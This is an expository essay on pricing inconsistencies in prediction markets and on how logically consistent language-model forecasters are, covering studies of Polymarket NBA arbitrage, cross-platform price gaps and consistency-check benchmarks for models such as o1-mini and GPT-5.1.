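Basketball betting provides some evidence that logical links between markets cause more pricing errors. A team that wins by more than five points has also won the game, so a bet on that margin should never cost more than a bet on the win. Polymarket trades the two bets in separate order books. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, took 75 million snapshots of the order books for 173 games in February and March 2026. They found 290 usable episodes of inconsistent prices across linked markets, but only 7 within single markets.

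The inconsistencies were brief and small. Half of those between linked markets lasted 16 seconds or less, and nearly all occurred during play, mostly in the final minutes, when each basket can change the odds abruptly. In about three-quarters of the episodes, a trader could have bought only about 15 shares, which would have earned about 15 cents at the median return of about 1%. The snapshots were several seconds apart, so they will have missed shorter episodes.

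Comparing two prices is one of the easiest computations. These errors arose because prices in one order book moved before those in the other, and they lasted because too little money was at stake for anyone to fix them faster.

Larger price gaps last much longer between exchanges. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, searched 102,275 events on ten platforms for matching bets. To narrow down over 5 billion possible pairs, they discarded those that differed in category or did not overlap in time, kept the 20 most similarly worded candidates for each event, and then had a language model compare the detailed rules. About 6% of the events had a counterpart on another platform. Even among the most heavily traded matches, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from the level at which arbitrage would stop being profitable.

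To compare prices across platforms, a trader has to check whether two bets are the same. Bets on New York's highest temperature, for instance, can have different results because one platform uses a weather station in Central Park and another uses one at LaGuardia Airport. Checking this takes careful reading, but not exponential time. Gebele and Matthes attribute the lasting price gaps mainly to traders being unable to offset a YES share on one platform against a NO share on another, so they have to leave money in both until the event is decided.

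None of these studies could have found the kind of error that, according to complexity theory, is hardest to find. Prices can be inconsistent across many markets even when every smaller group of them is coherent. Saguillo and colleagues examined only pairs of the 305 election markets, which contain about 4.7 million groups of three and 354 million groups of four. Researchers with limited computing power will mostly find simple arbitrage, whether or not more complicated opportunities exist.

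### Testing AI forecasters for arbitrage

AI forecasters are easier to test, because a researcher can ask about any combination of events. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checking the logical consistency of AI systems whose answers humans can't easily grade. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts, and the models failed even simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

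Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed a common measure for all such failures. It treats the forecasts as the opening prices of a market maker that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ gains log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The size of a violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If the forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, this is

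V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60% and about 0.057 for forecasts of 89% and 1%, although both sums miss 100% by ten points. The measure is stricter near 0 and 100%, where a small change in probability can mean a large change in the odds.

The researchers tested ten rules and counted a failure whenever V was at least 0.01. The table shows the results on questions from forecasting websites for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The last column shows how closely violations of each rule tracked the Brier score across forecasters. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

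| Requirement | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A and not-A add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 56% | 0.57 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 0.51 |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 65% | 0.20 |
| "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | 24% | 0.68 |
| "A or B" is within the limits set by A and B | 48% | 0.14 |
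| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 60% | 0.20 |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 41% | 0.92 |
| The same for a chain of three events | 30% | 0.78 |
| A equals the weighted average of "A given B" and "A given not-B" | 47% | 0.20 |

Less consistent forecasters were generally less accurate. Across all ten rules, the correlation was 0.62 on these questions and 0.49 on a second set based on news articles. But this may mostly reflect general ability, since the models' error rates on a standard knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores almost as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38. On the news questions, the relationship disappeared for some rules and reversed for others, including the first rule, where the correlation was −0.36.

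Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies the first rule perfectly. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers to remove any arbitrage. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

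In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on real outcomes reduced its arbitrage violations by 15% overall and by 75% on the limits for the probability of "A and B", but the model got worse at following the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.

### The 2026 models

More recent models are still inconsistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used a method that Andrews had proposed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) to test 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They divided a stock's possible returns for the next day into four ranges, which form 14 combinations that are neither impossible nor certain. For each combination, in a separate session, the model saw the stock's returns over the past 60 days and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall within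 that combination.

They then calculated the largest profit that a trader betting at the model's probabilities could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a small move in either direction, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader could gain 1.1 cents whatever happened by betting on a small fall, on a small rise, and against a small move in either direction, with each bet paying a third of a dollar if it won.

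The most consistent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar. The newer and more capable models didn't beat it. The least consistent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 20 cents. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked similarly on accuracy and consistency.

A system that could search the news also gave inconsistent forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it about 1,587 events, along with related questions that another model had written. When they asked separately for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, the sum typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the sum typically differed from 100% by about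 47 points.

These forecasters aren't epistemically efficient on such sets of questions, even relative to a person with a calculator. If a forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 122%, that person can predict that the errors in the two forecasts will add up to 22 points, and can bet against both without knowing which is wrong.

### Hard problems or ordinary mistakes

Checking a list of probabilities for coherence is NP-hard in general, but none of the questions in these studies was nearly that hard. In Andrews and Sarkar's main test, a forecaster could guarantee coherence by choosing four numbers that add up to 100% and deriving all 14 answers from them.

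When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt, the inconsistency fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. The main cause of the inconsistency was that the model had estimated each probability in a separate session, without access to its other answers. Random variation contributed little, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five attempts.

Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also made the forecasts less consistent, an effect that has nothing to do with computational hardness. A user's uninformed guess of 70% made them even less consistent. Telling the model to start from the frequencies in the past 60 days and then use its judgment also increased the inconsistency, whereas supplying the frequencies without that instruction reduced it.

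One result looks like an effect of complexity, but independent errors could also explain it. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, the guaranteed profit rose by about 0.24 cents per dollar. This wasn't only because there were more questions, since the more closely linked sets were still less consistent when they compared sets of equal size. A forecaster that made a small independent error in every answer would show the same pattern, because closely linked questions give its answers more ways to contradict one another. The o1-mini results also don't suggest that harder logic causes more failures, since the model failed the rule about opposites almost twice as often as the rule about chains of three events.

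Yuan and colleagues show that the contradictions are easy to remove but that removing them doesn't do much for accuracy. They compared several ways of revising GPT-5.1's forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations for opposites and sets of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% |
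| Have a trained model reconcile the forecasts and the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% |

The first method is a routine calculation for a small group of questions. The third was the most accurate because it could use evidence the forecaster had found while answering one question but not another. When it had no access to the forecaster's reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%. Most of the error therefore came from incomplete or badly weighed evidence, which also caused the contradictions.

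Hardness could still matter for much larger sets of questions. Yuan and colleagues write that cost and running time kept them from reconciling large numbers of related forecasts. The biggest problem in Andrews and Sarkar's study, four days of returns for one stock, has only 256 possible outcomes. A better test would use events with hundreds of logical links, show the forecaster all of them at once, and measure how errors and computing time grow with the number of events.
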